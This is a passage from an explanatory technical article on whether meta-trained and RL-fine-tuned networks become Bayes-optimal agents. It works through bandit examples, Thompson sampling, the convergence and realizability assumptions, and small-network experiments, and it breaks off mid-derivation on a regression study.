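# Do RL-Fine-Tuned Language Models Become Bayes-Optimal Agents? The Results, Their Convergence Assumptions, and What They Imply About Goals

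## Background: acting well when the task is unknown

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In its best-known successes, such as the board game Go, the agent practises one task until it does it well. Meta-reinforcement learning deals with a harder case, in which the agent faces many different tasks and isn't told which one it is doing. It must work this out while its actions are already being scored.

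This case has an ideal solution, the Bayes-optimal policy. Theory and small-scale experiments indicate that a neural network with memory learns to act Bayes-optimally when it is trained over many tasks until its objective is fully optimised. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, also go through RL, but as a comparatively short stage late in their training. Whether they also act Bayes-optimally matters for predicting how they will act when their situation is unclear, and what goals their behaviour serves.

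### Policy, return and history

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action the agent could take. The return is the total reward the agent collects, often with later rewards counting slightly less. If the task is known, the policy needs only the current state of the environment as its input. For example, a walker with a map of a maze can choose his next turn from his current position, regardless of how he got there.

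Without the map, the right action depends on what the agent has already seen. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef in a new kitchen. The robot may cook well, but every household keeps its pots in a different place, so whether it should open a given cupboard depends on which ones it has already opened. Its policy has to take into account the history, meaning the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far in the current task. In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes from the history alone, while the network's weights (its trained numerical parameters) stay fixed.

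The training process picks each task at random, with probabilities given by the task distribution. An agent's score is its expected return averaged over these tasks. The Bayes-optimal policy is the rule from histories to actions that has the highest score. It is best only on average and only for that distribution. For example, a chef that always goes straight to the cupboard by the window will beat it in kitchens where the pots are in that cupboard.

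### The belief as part of the state

A history gets longer with each step, but only its evidence about the task is useful for deciding what to do next. Bayes' rule turns that evidence into a belief, which is a probability for every task the agent might be facing, given the history so far. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing agent whose belief about how slippery the track is becomes more precise with experience. The belief starts as the task prior. For the policy that does best on the task distribution, that prior is the task distribution itself.

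The Bayes-adaptive formulation, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Duff (2002), makes the belief part of the state. Researchers call the pair (s, b) a hyperstate, where s is the state of the environment and b is the belief. The reward for taking action a in (s, b) is the average of the rewards for a in s across the possible tasks, weighted by each task's probability under b. The probability of reaching a next state s′ is the same kind of weighted average. After the agent observes s′ and the reward, Bayes' rule determines the new belief b′.

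The unknown task has now become a known one, whose state happens to include what the agent has learned. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out, the Bayes-optimal policy then follows by backward induction: solve the last step for every hyperstate, use the answers to solve the step before it, and carry on back to the start. With n steps left, the value of a hyperstate is

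V(s, b, n) = max over a of [ expected reward of a under b + expected V(s′, b′, n − 1) ].

The expected reward measures the action's immediate benefit. The value of the next hyperstate covers everything the action leads to, including the benefit of what it reveals, because the action affects the next belief as well as the next state. The formula contains no separate bonus for curiosity. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) stress in *VariBAD* that a Bayes-optimal agent gathers information only so far as this raises its expected return within the time it has (the horizon).

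Some researchers give the agent a few practice episodes whose rewards do not count, and Beck and colleagues note that this changes the best policy. With practice episodes, the chef may do best to search every drawer before it starts to cook. If rewards count from the first step, it may do better to look for the utensils while the water is heating. The formula above corresponds to the standard meta-RL objective with no practice episodes.

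### The known-task optimum and Thompson sampling

The Bayes-optimal policy is different from the known-task optimum, which is the best policy for an agent that knows the task from the start. Such an agent has nothing to learn about the task, so it never explores, and its return is an upper bound for all other agents. An agent's regret is the difference between this upper bound and its own return. A Bayes-optimal agent usually has some regret, but no other policy that starts without knowing the task has less regret on average over the task distribution.

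Thompson sampling is a shortcut for acting when the task is unknown. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief, acts as though that hypothesis were true, updates the belief on what happens, and draws again. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) dates the method to 1933, when Thompson proposed it for allocating effort in clinical trials. The method takes little compute because the agent only has to solve one fully specified task at a time. It also explores sensibly, since in a simple choice among options the agent tries each one with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. But the agent always acts as though it already knows the task, so it never picks an action in order to learn about the task.

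Zintgraf and colleagues compare Bayes-optimal exploration with Thompson sampling in a small grid where the agent must walk to a goal hidden somewhere in a marked area. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the area systematically. Thompson sampling picks a cell where the goal could be, takes the shortest route there, then picks another, so it revisits cells it has already checked. The agents had six episodes of 15 steps each. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an optimal agent that knows where the goal is, while Thompson sampling took all six episodes to reach that level.

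According to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a network that learns to predict what an expert who knows the task would do becomes a Thompson sampler. To become a Bayes-optimal agent, the network must be trained on reward instead.

### One known arm and one unknown arm

A bandit problem small enough to solve by hand shows how these policies compare. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, and in this one the agent can pull either of two arms. The known arm pays 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing. The unknown arm pays 1 with a fixed probability that the agent does not know, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) credits Bradt and co-workers with the optimal solution for problems of this type, in 1956.

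The belief about the unknown arm depends only on the number of pulls and the number of successes. After k successes in m pulls, the probability that the next pull succeeds is (k + 1)/(m + 2). This probability starts at 1/2, then becomes 2/3 if the first pull succeeds or 1/3 if it fails.

Suppose the agent has two pulls. If it pulls the known arm both times, it earns 2 × 0.55 = 1.100 on average. If it tries the unknown arm first, the calculation is as follows.

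- The first pull earns 0.5 on average.
- Half the time that pull succeeds. The unknown arm now has an expected payment of 2/3, which is more than 0.55, so the agent pulls it again.
- The other half of the time it fails. The expected payment is now 1/3, so the agent switches to the known arm and earns 0.55.

The total is 0.5 + 0.5(2/3 + 0.55) = 1.108. Trying the unknown arm lowers the expected reward by 0.05 on the first pull and raises it by 0.058 on the second, since the agent keeps the arm only if the first pull succeeds. The net gain is 0.008, or less than one per cent.

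With three pulls, always pulling the known arm earns 1.650. An agent that starts with the unknown arm earns 0.5 on the first pull, as before, and then has two pulls left.

- After a failure it does best to take the known arm twice, for 1.100. One more try of the unknown arm would bring the value of those two pulls down to 0.883.
- After a success it pulls the unknown arm again and expects 2/3. If that pull also succeeds (probability 2/3), the expected payment rises to 3/4 and the agent stays. If it fails (probability 1/3), the expected payment drops to 1/2 and the agent moves to the known arm. These two pulls are worth 2/3 + (2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(0.55) = 1.350.

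The total is 0.5 + 0.5(1.350 + 1.100) = 1.725. The gain over the known arm is now 0.075, about 4.5 per cent, because the agent has more time to use what it learns. An agent that takes the known arm first and only then experiments loses most of this gain, earning 0.55 + 1.108 = 1.658.

By the same arithmetic, an agent that knew the unknown arm's true probability would always pull the better arm and earn 0.651 per pull on average.

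| Policy | Two pulls | Three pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Known-task optimum | 1.303 | 1.954 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.108 | 1.725 |
| Always the known arm | 1.100 | 1.650 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.074 | 1.634 |

Thompson sampling comes last here, behind an agent that never explores. With so few pulls, it has little time to use what it learns from exploring, and it still explores on the final pull, when new information can no longer help.

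The gain from exploring depends partly on the numbers chosen. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) shows that in problems of this type, the agent should start with the unknown arm only if the known arm yields less than a break-even value. For two pulls that value is 0.556, so a known arm at 0.55 is just below it. For three pulls it is 0.591. A longer horizon or a worse known arm would increase the gain from exploring.

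With two pulls, however, an agent that never explores earns more than 99 per cent of the best possible score, although it lacks the one behaviour that sets the Bayes-optimal agent apart. An experimenter who compared the two policies by playing them would need about 60,000 games with each before the expected gap reached two standard errors, or about 1,200 with three pulls. A training process that learns from sampled rewards has to detect the same small difference, and a high score is weak evidence that the resulting agent has learned to explore.

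### Meta-training and language-model training

The two-arm problem involves only a handful of beliefs. In most problems of interest, the belief is hard to compute, and planning over all the beliefs that might follow is harder still. Zintgraf and colleagues call the exact solution intractable for all but the smallest tasks. Meta-training avoids the calculation by having a network learn the policy from experience.

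RL², which Beck and colleagues treat as a standard example of meta-training, uses a recurrent network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Training picks a task from the task distribution, clears the memory and lets the network act for a whole trial, which may span several episodes. At each step the network receives the current state along with its own previous action and reward. An ordinary RL algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the trial, and training moves on to other tasks. The weights therefore change slowly over many tasks, while within a task only the memory changes, and it can change at every step. A robot trained this way can learn not to touch a hot stove a second time. The history holds enough information to work out the belief, so the network can in principle reach the Bayes-optimal policy. This policy has been proved to be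 the optimum of the training objective, but the proof does not guarantee that training reaches it. Ortega and colleagues, whose analysis assumes that it does, call this "a very strong assumption".

Before RL begins, developers pretrain a language model, without reward, to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the text before it. They commonly go on to train it on examples of good answers. In RL fine-tuning, the model writes answers to prompts or works through tasks, a scorer grades the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs with high grades more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. The model before RL is called the reference policy, and many set-ups add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from it.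 *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematical reasoning as a process in which the prompt is the starting state, each stretch of reasoning is an action that lengthens the text, and a verifier checks the final answer.

In both meta-RL and RL fine-tuning of language models, a network that can use what came earlier receives reward over many tasks. But Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual objective for reasoning models does not require any exploration within an answer, since a policy that has memorised the solutions to its training problems can already be optimal. The network in a typical meta-RL experiment also starts with random weights and learns all its behaviour from reward, while a language model already has a large stock of behaviour when RL begins. RL may then stop long before the objective is fully optimised, so a result about fully trained agents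 may not describe a briefly fine-tuned model.

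## Why training over many tasks has a Bayes-optimal agent as its optimum

Ortega and colleagues link meta-training to Bayes-optimal behaviour with a short argument, first for networks that predict and then for networks that act. The argument identifies the network that would score best on the training objective, but it does not establish whether training finds that network, or how fast.

### Prediction

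Suppose there are two tasks, each of which is to predict the tosses of a different coin. One coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Training picks one of them at random and tosses it repeatedly, and a network gives the probability of heads before each toss. The network sees the earlier tosses but is not told which coin was picked.

The training signal is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to what actually happened. Confident wrong predictions therefore cost the most. Let P(θ) be the probability that training picks task θ, P(x | θ) the probability that this task produces the sequence x, and q(x) the probability the network gives to x. The expected log-loss is

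sum over θ of P(θ) × [ sum over x of P(x | θ) × (−log q(x)) ].

The term −log q(x) does not contain θ, because the network sees only the sequence. The sum over tasks therefore applies only to the other two terms, and the expected log-loss becomes

sum over x of P(x) × (−log q(x)), where P(x) = sum over θ of P(θ) × P(x | θ).

P(x) is the mixture distribution. It measures how often x turns up in training, whichever task produced it. The expected log-loss is now the cross-entropy between the mixture and the network's distribution, which has two parts:

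cross-entropy = entropy of P + KL(P ‖ q).

The entropy does not depend on the network. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from P. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the mixture has the lowest possible loss. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) also states that a predictor's excess loss over the mixture equals this divergence.

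The mixture may look like a fixed average of the tasks, but its predictions change as evidence comes in. Given a history of earlier observations, its probability for the next one is

P(next | history) = sum over θ of P(θ | history) × P(next | θ, history).

Here P(θ | history) is the belief that Bayes' rule gives. Statisticians call the whole expression the posterior predictive distribution.

A network could learn this by matching frequencies in its training data, without applying Bayes' rule. On average, 1,000 training sequences include 500 from each coin. The first toss lands heads in 400 of the sequences from the 80 per cent coin and in 100 from the other. Of the 500 sequences that start with heads, 320 + 20 = 340 also have heads on the second toss. A network that matches this frequency gives heads a probability of 0.68 after one head, the same as Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues describe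 the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, because each history occurs with the different tasks in proportion to their probability given that history.

Adapting in this way lowers the loss. Over two tosses, the expected loss is 2 bits for a network that always predicts 0.5 and 1.904 bits for the mixture. Since P(x) is at least P(θ) × P(x | θ), the mixture's total loss on any sequence is at most −log P(θ) higher than that of a predictor that is given the task θ. With two equally likely coins, the difference is at most one bit, however long the sequence.

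### Decisions

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so the distribution of histories depends on the policy as well as the task. Let π(a | h) be the probability that the policy gives to action a after history h, and P(o | θ, h, a) the probability that task θ responds with o, which includes the reward. The probability of a whole trial, averaged over tasks, is

[ product over steps of π(a | h) ] × [ sum over θ of P(θ) × product over steps of P(o | θ, h, a) ].

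The agent does not know the task, so the policy's terms do not contain θ and cancel when we compute the belief with Bayes' rule. The response to an action is therefore evidence about the task, but the agent's choice of that action is not.

The second bracket describes a single environment, in which each response has the probability

P(o | h, a) = sum over θ of P(θ | h) × P(o | θ, h, a).

Any policy's average return over the task distribution equals its expected return in this one environment. The environment is the Bayes-adaptive problem introduced earlier, with the history replacing the state and belief. Backward induction solves it in the same way, so the policy with the highest expected return is Bayes-optimal.

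In one sense the conclusion follows from the definitions, because meta-training maximises the same average return that defines the Bayes-optimal policy. The derivation also shows that the best policy acts as though it held a belief about the task and planned with it. The agent might compute such beliefs internally, but *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) points out that it does not have to.

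In the two-arm problem, for example, training draws a new payment probability for the unknown arm in each game. An algorithm that learns from average returns can discover how often a second success follows a first, and that trying the unknown arm first has a small advantage.

### Expert actions as the training signal

As mentioned earlier, training a network to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task produces Thompson sampling instead. The argument for prediction explains why. The training signal is the log-loss on the expert's action and the task is again hidden from the network, so the lowest loss belongs to the policy

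π(a | h) = sum over θ of P(θ | h) × P(expert takes a | θ, h).

If each task has one best action, this policy is Thompson sampling, meaning that it takes each action with the probability, given the history, that the action is the best one.

The two signals lead to different behaviour in the two-arm problem with two pulls. The expert pulls the unknown arm only if its true payment probability is above 0.55, which holds in 45 per cent of games at the start. The table shows how often each agent would pull the unknown arm if training reached the optimum.

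| History | Training on expert actions | Training on return |
|---|---|---|
| No pulls yet | 45% | 100% |
| Unknown arm succeeded once | 70% | 100% |
| Unknown arm failed once | 20% | 0% |

The gap in return is small here, at 1.074 against 1.108, but it can be large when the agent has to use a step to get information. For example, suppose an agent has ten steps and faces ten closed doors, one of which hides a prize worth 1 each time the agent opens it. A sign shows which door is right, and reading it takes one step. The Bayes-optimal agent reads the sign and then earns 9. An expert who already knows which door is right has no reason to read the sign, so a network that imitates the expert perfectly never reads it either. It tries the doors one by one until it finds the prize, and earns 5.5 on average.

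In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the best action in a given state from a record of interactions with one task. They proved that a slightly modified version of the method produces posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several states.

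The proof by Lee and colleagues assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly and that whatever chose the recorded actions did not know the task. Otherwise the actions themselves would be clues to the task. If an expert chose them, for example, the network could copy the arm that appears most often.

What the network learns also depends on which expert's actions it is trained to predict. According to *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), a network trained on optimal actions learns to imitate Thompson sampling, even if a poor algorithm produced the histories. If the actions come from a learning algorithm instead, the network learns to imitate that algorithm.

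A training signal with a better optimum does not always produce a better agent. For example, Lee and colleagues compared their network with RL², which trains on return, in a navigation task with goals that neither had seen in training. Their network reached a higher final return, though the comparison was uneven because RL² had four episodes to adapt and their network had 40.

### The assumptions

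The derivation depends on several conditions, and the consequences differ depending on which one fails.

The most demanding assumption is that training reaches the minimum of its loss or the maximum of its return. Ortega and colleagues note that this depends on the network, the optimiser, the shape of the loss and the set of tasks. If different histories rarely call for the same behaviour, the number of cases the network must learn can grow exponentially with the length of the trial. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) accept in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that limited data and imperfect optimisation may keep the most advanced language models out of the Bayesian regime, but they expect models to approach it as they improve.

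That expectation is easier to justify for prediction than for action. In prediction, the excess loss measures the distance from the Bayesian predictor, so a network with almost no excess loss must make almost the same predictions as that predictor on sequences that are common in training. An agent with near-optimal return, however, can act differently from the Bayes-optimal agent, as in the earlier example of the agent that never explores.

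Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) report in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of meta-training, meaning that training stops changing an agent once it is Bayes-optimal. In their experiments, small trained networks closely matched Bayes-optimal agents. The fixed-point result does not establish that training reaches a Bayes-optimal agent from every starting point, or how quickly it approaches one.

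Realizability is the condition that some setting of the weights produces the optimal policy. Without it, even perfect training finds only the best policy the network can represent. For a predictor, this is the available distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the mixture. For an agent, it is the available policy with the highest return, which may behave very differently from the Bayes-optimal one.

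Memory is a special case of this. Genewein and colleagues (2023) prove that a predictor without memory cannot in general match the mixture, however powerful it is otherwise. The same argument covers predictors that see only a fixed number of recent observations, although a longer window should allow a better approximation. In the two-arm problem, an agent that cannot remember the result of its first pull gains nothing from exploring, so its best policy is to take the known arm every time.

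The memory must also start each trial in the same state. Ortega and colleagues impose this so that the network has to average over all the tasks at the start. If the starting state varied with the task, it would carry information about the task before the first observation, and the network's initial belief would differ from the task distribution.

The task distribution has to stay fixed during training because it determines the optimal agent's prior. If the mix of tasks shifts, as it may when developers apply RL to language models, the optimum shifts too.

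Problems can also arise after training, if the agent meets tasks from a different distribution. If a Bayesian agent starts by giving a task zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. A new mixture of familiar tasks can also cause problems. Genewein and colleagues (2025) trained networks on coins of every possible bias, then tried to adapt them to a pair of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 by adding a well-chosen prefix to the input. No prefix made the networks optimal for the pair, because evidence about a coin narrows the belief towards a single bias and cannot leave it evenly split between two. Changing the weights could solve this problem.

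The derivation also fixes the horizon by counting rewards after the last step as zero. The optimal policy can change with the number of steps. For example, if the known arm pays 0.57, the Bayes-optimal agent starts with the known arm when it has two pulls and with the unknown arm when it has three. Training on two-pull games gives an agent no reason to start with the unknown arm when it has three pulls, unless it learned to take the horizon into account.

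Longer trials also give the network inputs longer than those it was trained on, so its behaviour depends on how well it generalises. In their 2023 study, Genewein and colleagues trained predictors on sequences of 256 observations and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. Every type of network performed worse on the longer sequences, though still reasonably well.

Finally, an agent has to explore enough during training. A predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts, but an agent only sees the results of the actions it takes. If training starts from a policy that always pulls the known arm, no game will include a pull of the unknown arm. The algorithm then has no data showing that exploring leads to higher reward, even though it does on average.

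Ortega and colleagues deal with this by starting from a random policy. Their network estimates the value of each action, and the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated value of a). Training starts at β = 0, where all actions are equally likely, and raises β gradually so that the agent tries many poor actions before it settles on the ones with the highest estimates. If β rises too fast, the agent may settle before its estimates are accurate. Ortega and colleagues say that a good schedule usually has to be found by trial and error.

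### Histories the agent never reaches

Even if all these conditions hold, the result does not determine all of the agent's behaviour. Expected return weights each history by the probability that the agent reaches it, so if the policy never leads to a history, what the agent would do there has no effect on its score.

In the two-pull game, for example, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the unknown arm first, so it never reaches a history in which it has already pulled the known arm. One agent that starts this way might respond to that history by pulling the known arm again, and another by switching to the unknown arm. Pulling the known arm again is better, but both agents earn 1.108 in ordinary play, so training on their returns doesn't favor either one.

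Ortega and colleagues define the optimal policy more strictly, as one that maximises the value after every possible history. Backward induction finds such a policy because it solves for the best action after every history, including those that never occur. Training on return does not necessarily find one. Random actions early in training give the agent some experience of histories it would otherwise not encounter, but this experience becomes rarer as the agent settles on its preferred actions. After that, the agent's response to those histories depends on what the network retained and how it generalises.

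The gap matters when something other than the agent determines part of the history. If a person makes the first pull and then hands the game to the agent, an agent with the highest possible return in training may still make a poor second pull. Prediction has a similar gap because the log-loss does not constrain the network's predictions after a sequence that never occurs in training.

### Training for risk and ambiguity

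The Bayes-optimal agent is the optimum of one particular training scheme, and other schemes can have different optima. An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral, so it considers only the average return and ignores the spread. For example, it is indifferent between a certain payment of 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1. Ortega and colleagues warn that risk-neutral strategies can be brittle if the agent's model of the world is wrong.

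Grau-Moya and colleagues found that they could produce other attitudes to risk by changing the experience an agent receives in training. In their scheme, the environment takes account of how much the agent values each outcome. If T(o | a) is the normal probability of outcome o after action a, and V(o) is the agent's current estimate of that outcome's value, training draws outcomes with a probability proportional to

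T(o | a) × exp(β × V(o)).

In this formula β controls the attitude to risk. If β is negative, outcomes the agent values highly become rarer. If it is positive, they become more common. For small β, the agent learns to value an action at approximately

average value + β × variance.

An urn with five green marbles worth +1 and five red ones worth −1 has an average value of 0 and a variance of 1. With β = −0.5, training draws a green marble about 27 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, so the agent learns to value a draw at −0.46. The approximation gives −0.5. The agent will prefer a certain reward of 0 to a draw from the urn, because its training made it undervalue the draw.

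The researchers tested agents on 66 mixtures of ten marbles, with the agents choosing each time between the mixed urn and a certain payment of 0. Agents trained with β = −1 mostly took the certain payment, and agents with higher values of β chose the mixed urn more often. With β = 0, which is ordinary meta-training, the theoretical optimum is risk-neutral, and the agents came close to it but did not fully reach it, even though the game involved only one decision. The researchers suggest that noise in the training updates or RL's tendency to overestimate values may be responsible.

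Ambiguity is a different kind of uncertainty, in which the agent does not know the probabilities. A Bayes-optimal agent is neutral to ambiguity too, because it acts as though its prior gave the right probabilities. To produce agents that are not neutral, Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained an ensemble of separate networks on the same marbles. The networks gave similar values for urns they had seen in training, but their values diverged when an urn contained a new colour. The researchers then trained another network to choose between urns based on the ensemble's values, using blue marbles, which the ensemble had never seen.

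The test used yellow marbles, which were new to every agent. Agents tended to avoid urns with many yellow marbles if the blue marbles had brought losses in training, and to choose those urns if the blue marbles had brought gains. The same pattern appeared in a small grid world, where agents with good experiences of novelty picked up more of the unfamiliar grey marbles than agents with bad experiences did.

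## What small networks do when trained to convergence

Researchers can test whether training produces a Bayes-optimal agent in practice by training a network for a long time on a problem simple enough to solve exactly, then comparing the network with the solution. Mikulik and colleagues did this in detail in 2020, and their networks came very close to the optimum. Later studies used harder prediction problems or a limited set of training tasks, and their results fit the theory less closely.

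### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In the prediction tasks, the network gives probabilities for the next observation, which may be a coin toss, one of three symbols, or a number from an exponential or normal distribution. The bandit tasks have two unknown arms, with rewards that are either all-or-nothing or normally distributed. Every episode lasts 20 steps and starts with a fresh draw of the hidden quantities, such as the coin's bias.

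The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks with memory cells that can hold information over many steps. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, for 10 million steps in the prediction tasks and 100 million in the bandit tasks. Layers three units wide would have been enough in principle for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks took longer to train and gave noisier results, so the researchers used wider layers, with 32 units for prediction and 256 for the bandits.

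### Gittins indices

The optimal predictor is easy to compute in these tasks. For a coin, it depends only on the number of heads and tails so far. Bandits are harder because the agent has to plan ahead. With 20 pulls and two arms that either succeed or fail on each pull, backward induction covers 8,855 combinations of successes and failures, and the number grows quickly with more arms.

Mikulik and colleagues avoided this by using Gittins indices, which John Gittins described in 1979. A Gittins index scores a single arm without reference to the others. Suppose the agent can choose only between this arm and a known arm that always gives the same reward. The index is the fixed reward at which both choices are equally good. It is the break-even value from the earlier two-arm problem, but for a game that never ends and discounts later rewards at a constant rate. In such a game, an agent that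 always pulls the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if the arms are independent.

The index includes the value of what the agent might learn. For example, if all payment probabilities are equally likely at the start, an untried arm and an arm that has paid out on 100 of 200 pulls both have an expected payment of 1/2. The untried arm has the higher index because a few pulls could reveal that it pays out much more often than half the time, while another pull of the familiar arm would barely change the agent's belief.

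The guarantee does not fully cover a game that stops after 20 pulls. In such a game, an index rule is only approximately optimal if both arms are unknown, so the benchmark for the bandit tasks may be slightly below the true optimum.

### Comparing behaviour

For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues gave the trained network and the optimal predictor the same observations. They measured the KL divergence between the two predictions at each step, summed it over each episode and averaged the sums over 500 episodes. The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

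Bandit agents are harder to compare action by action because several actions can be equally good. For instance, when a game has two identical untried arms, either is a correct first choice. The researchers therefore compared average rewards and again found almost no difference.

The bandit result is weaker than the prediction result because comparing rewards misses differences in behaviour that barely affect the reward. In the earlier game with two pulls, an agent that never explores would come within 0.008 of the optimum and pass the test. Exploration matters much more in a game with 20 pulls and two unknown arms, so the networks cannot have ignored one of the arms altogether. They could still differ from the optimal agent in rare situations or when the arms look similar.

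### Progress during training

To study convergence, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task, starting from different random weights. They saved copies of each network during training and measured how far each copy's behaviour was from the optimal agent's and from that of the other networks. The networks behaved differently early on, then approached the optimum along similar paths.

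The networks came close to optimal behaviour earlier in training on some steps of an episode than on others, a pattern the researchers describe as staggered. If training had stopped partway, a network could have been nearly optimal in one part of an episode and clearly worse in another, and its average score would not have shown the difference.

### Comparing internal states

Two agents can behave alike and still work differently inside. Ortega and colleagues also make the stronger theoretical claim that a meta-trained network's memory tracks the same information as the Bayesian belief. For a coin, that information is the counts of heads and tails.

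Mikulik and colleagues tested the claim using simulation, a concept from computer science. Each agent has an internal state, a rule for updating it after each observation, and a rule for turning it into an output. Agent A simulates agent B if every state of B can be translated into a state of A from which A produces the same outputs and moves to the matching next states.

The researchers could not expect a perfect translation between continuous memories, so they looked for an approximate one:

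- They reduced the LSTM's memory, which holds 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks, to between two and four dimensions. This is as many as the optimal agent needs, and it captured 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in the trained networks' memory.
- They trained a separate small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, using 500 episodes.
- On 500 new episodes, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the outputs changed when they replaced the original state with its translation.

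The optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, with small errors in both states and outputs. The networks simulated the optimal agent less well, and in some tasks their outputs were clearly wrong.

The researchers think this asymmetry arises because the networks remember more than they need. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the optimal agent in the same state, since the order of the tosses is irrelevant, but they may leave the network in two different states. Translating the network's states into the optimal agent's is then easy, because both map to the same state. An exact translation in the other direction is impossible, because the optimal agent's state doesn't record which of the two states the network was in. The training objective doesn't reward a network for forgetting irrelevant details. The method may also have widened the gap, because when the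 researchers inserted a translated state into the network, they set the remaining dimensions of its memory to their average values.

In many tasks, the researchers could translate between the optimal agent's states and those of a network with random weights about as accurately as after training, even though the untrained network's outputs were poor. They suspect that a large random network puts almost every history into a different memory state, so the counts can be recovered from that state even though the network has never learned to count.

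This affects how to interpret any study that finds a belief encoded in a network's memory, because the network may not use a belief that an observer can extract. The error in outputs is better evidence because it shows whether the translated state leads to the right behaviour.

Transformers with random weights also contain useful structure. Genewein and colleagues (2025) made an untrained transformer's predictions nearly Bayes-optimal on coin tasks by tuning only a short prefix of numerical vectors placed before its input. The predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than those used to tune the prefix, and the same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

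### Networks with too little memory

Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that could not represent the optimal agent. These networks had a window of the most recent steps instead of an LSTM's memory. Short windows sharply reduced performance. In some tasks, such as predicting one of three symbols, a window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance. In others, performance levelled off as the window grew, which suggests that access to the history is not always enough.

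The researchers limit their conclusion to cases that meet two of the conditions discussed earlier, realizability and convergence. They warn that one or both may fail in more complex tasks, and say further study is needed to understand what kind of suboptimal agent would result. Their tasks were short and simple, and they trained the networks long enough to approach the optimum, so the experiments mainly show that both conditions can hold.

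### A coin that changes without warning

In 2023, Genewein and colleagues made the prediction problem harder by having networks predict tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unannounced points in a sequence of 256 tosses. A good predictor has to consider when the bias may have last changed and what it may be now. Relying on too many old tosses makes it slow to react to a change, but discarding them too readily wastes evidence.

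The best predictor depends on how changes in the coin's bias are distributed. In one version, a change occurs at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2. If it does, each half has a change at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on, which produces four changes on average. In another, a change becomes less likely the longer the current bias has lasted. Both versions have efficient algorithms for computing the Bayes-optimal prediction, but these are much more complicated than counting heads and tails.

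The researchers trained five types of network, including LSTMs and transformers, each from ten random starts. Every type came close to optimal from its best start, though the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error in the midpoint version. Judging by the median results, some types trained less reliably than others. But in the version where changes become less likely over time, all the networks matched the optimal predictor almost exactly from every start.

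The networks had learned the particular pattern of changes in their training data. When Genewein and colleagues tested them on longer sequences, the networks still used a prior suited to the shorter ones, and their accuracy fell. In a sequence of 512 tosses, the midpoint version makes a change most likely at toss 256, where the training sequences ended. If no change happened there, every type of network except the transformer predicted better than the optimal algorithm for the longer sequence, but if one did, the networks gave it too low a probability and did worse.

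Among networks from the midpoint version, those that had matched the optimal predictor best in training tended to perform worst when the researchers tested them on changes with a different distribution.

### A limited set of training tasks

Both groups generated new coins or bandits throughout training, so their networks never had a fixed list of tasks to memorise. If training reuses a limited set of tasks, a network might learn either of two priors.

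Suppose a factory makes coins of every possible bias, but training uses only two, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. After six heads in ten tosses, a Bayesian who started by assuming the coin was equally likely to be either of these two gives heads a probability of 0.76 on the next toss. One who started by assuming every bias was equally likely gives 0.58, which is a better prediction for a new, fair coin but a worse one for the training coins.

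In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call a predictor "memorising" if its prior covers only the training tasks, and "generalising" if its prior covers the whole family those tasks came from. Both are Bayesian, but only the memorising predictor minimises the training loss.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which one transformers learn. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw eight numbers and predicted a target, the weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. It then saw the true target and moved on to the next input, for up to 16 examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of weight lists from a normal distribution and trained the network only on those.

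The memorising predictor averages the training lists and gives more influence to those that fit the examples. If S is the sum of a list's squared errors so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, the list's influence is proportional to

exp(−S / 2σ²).

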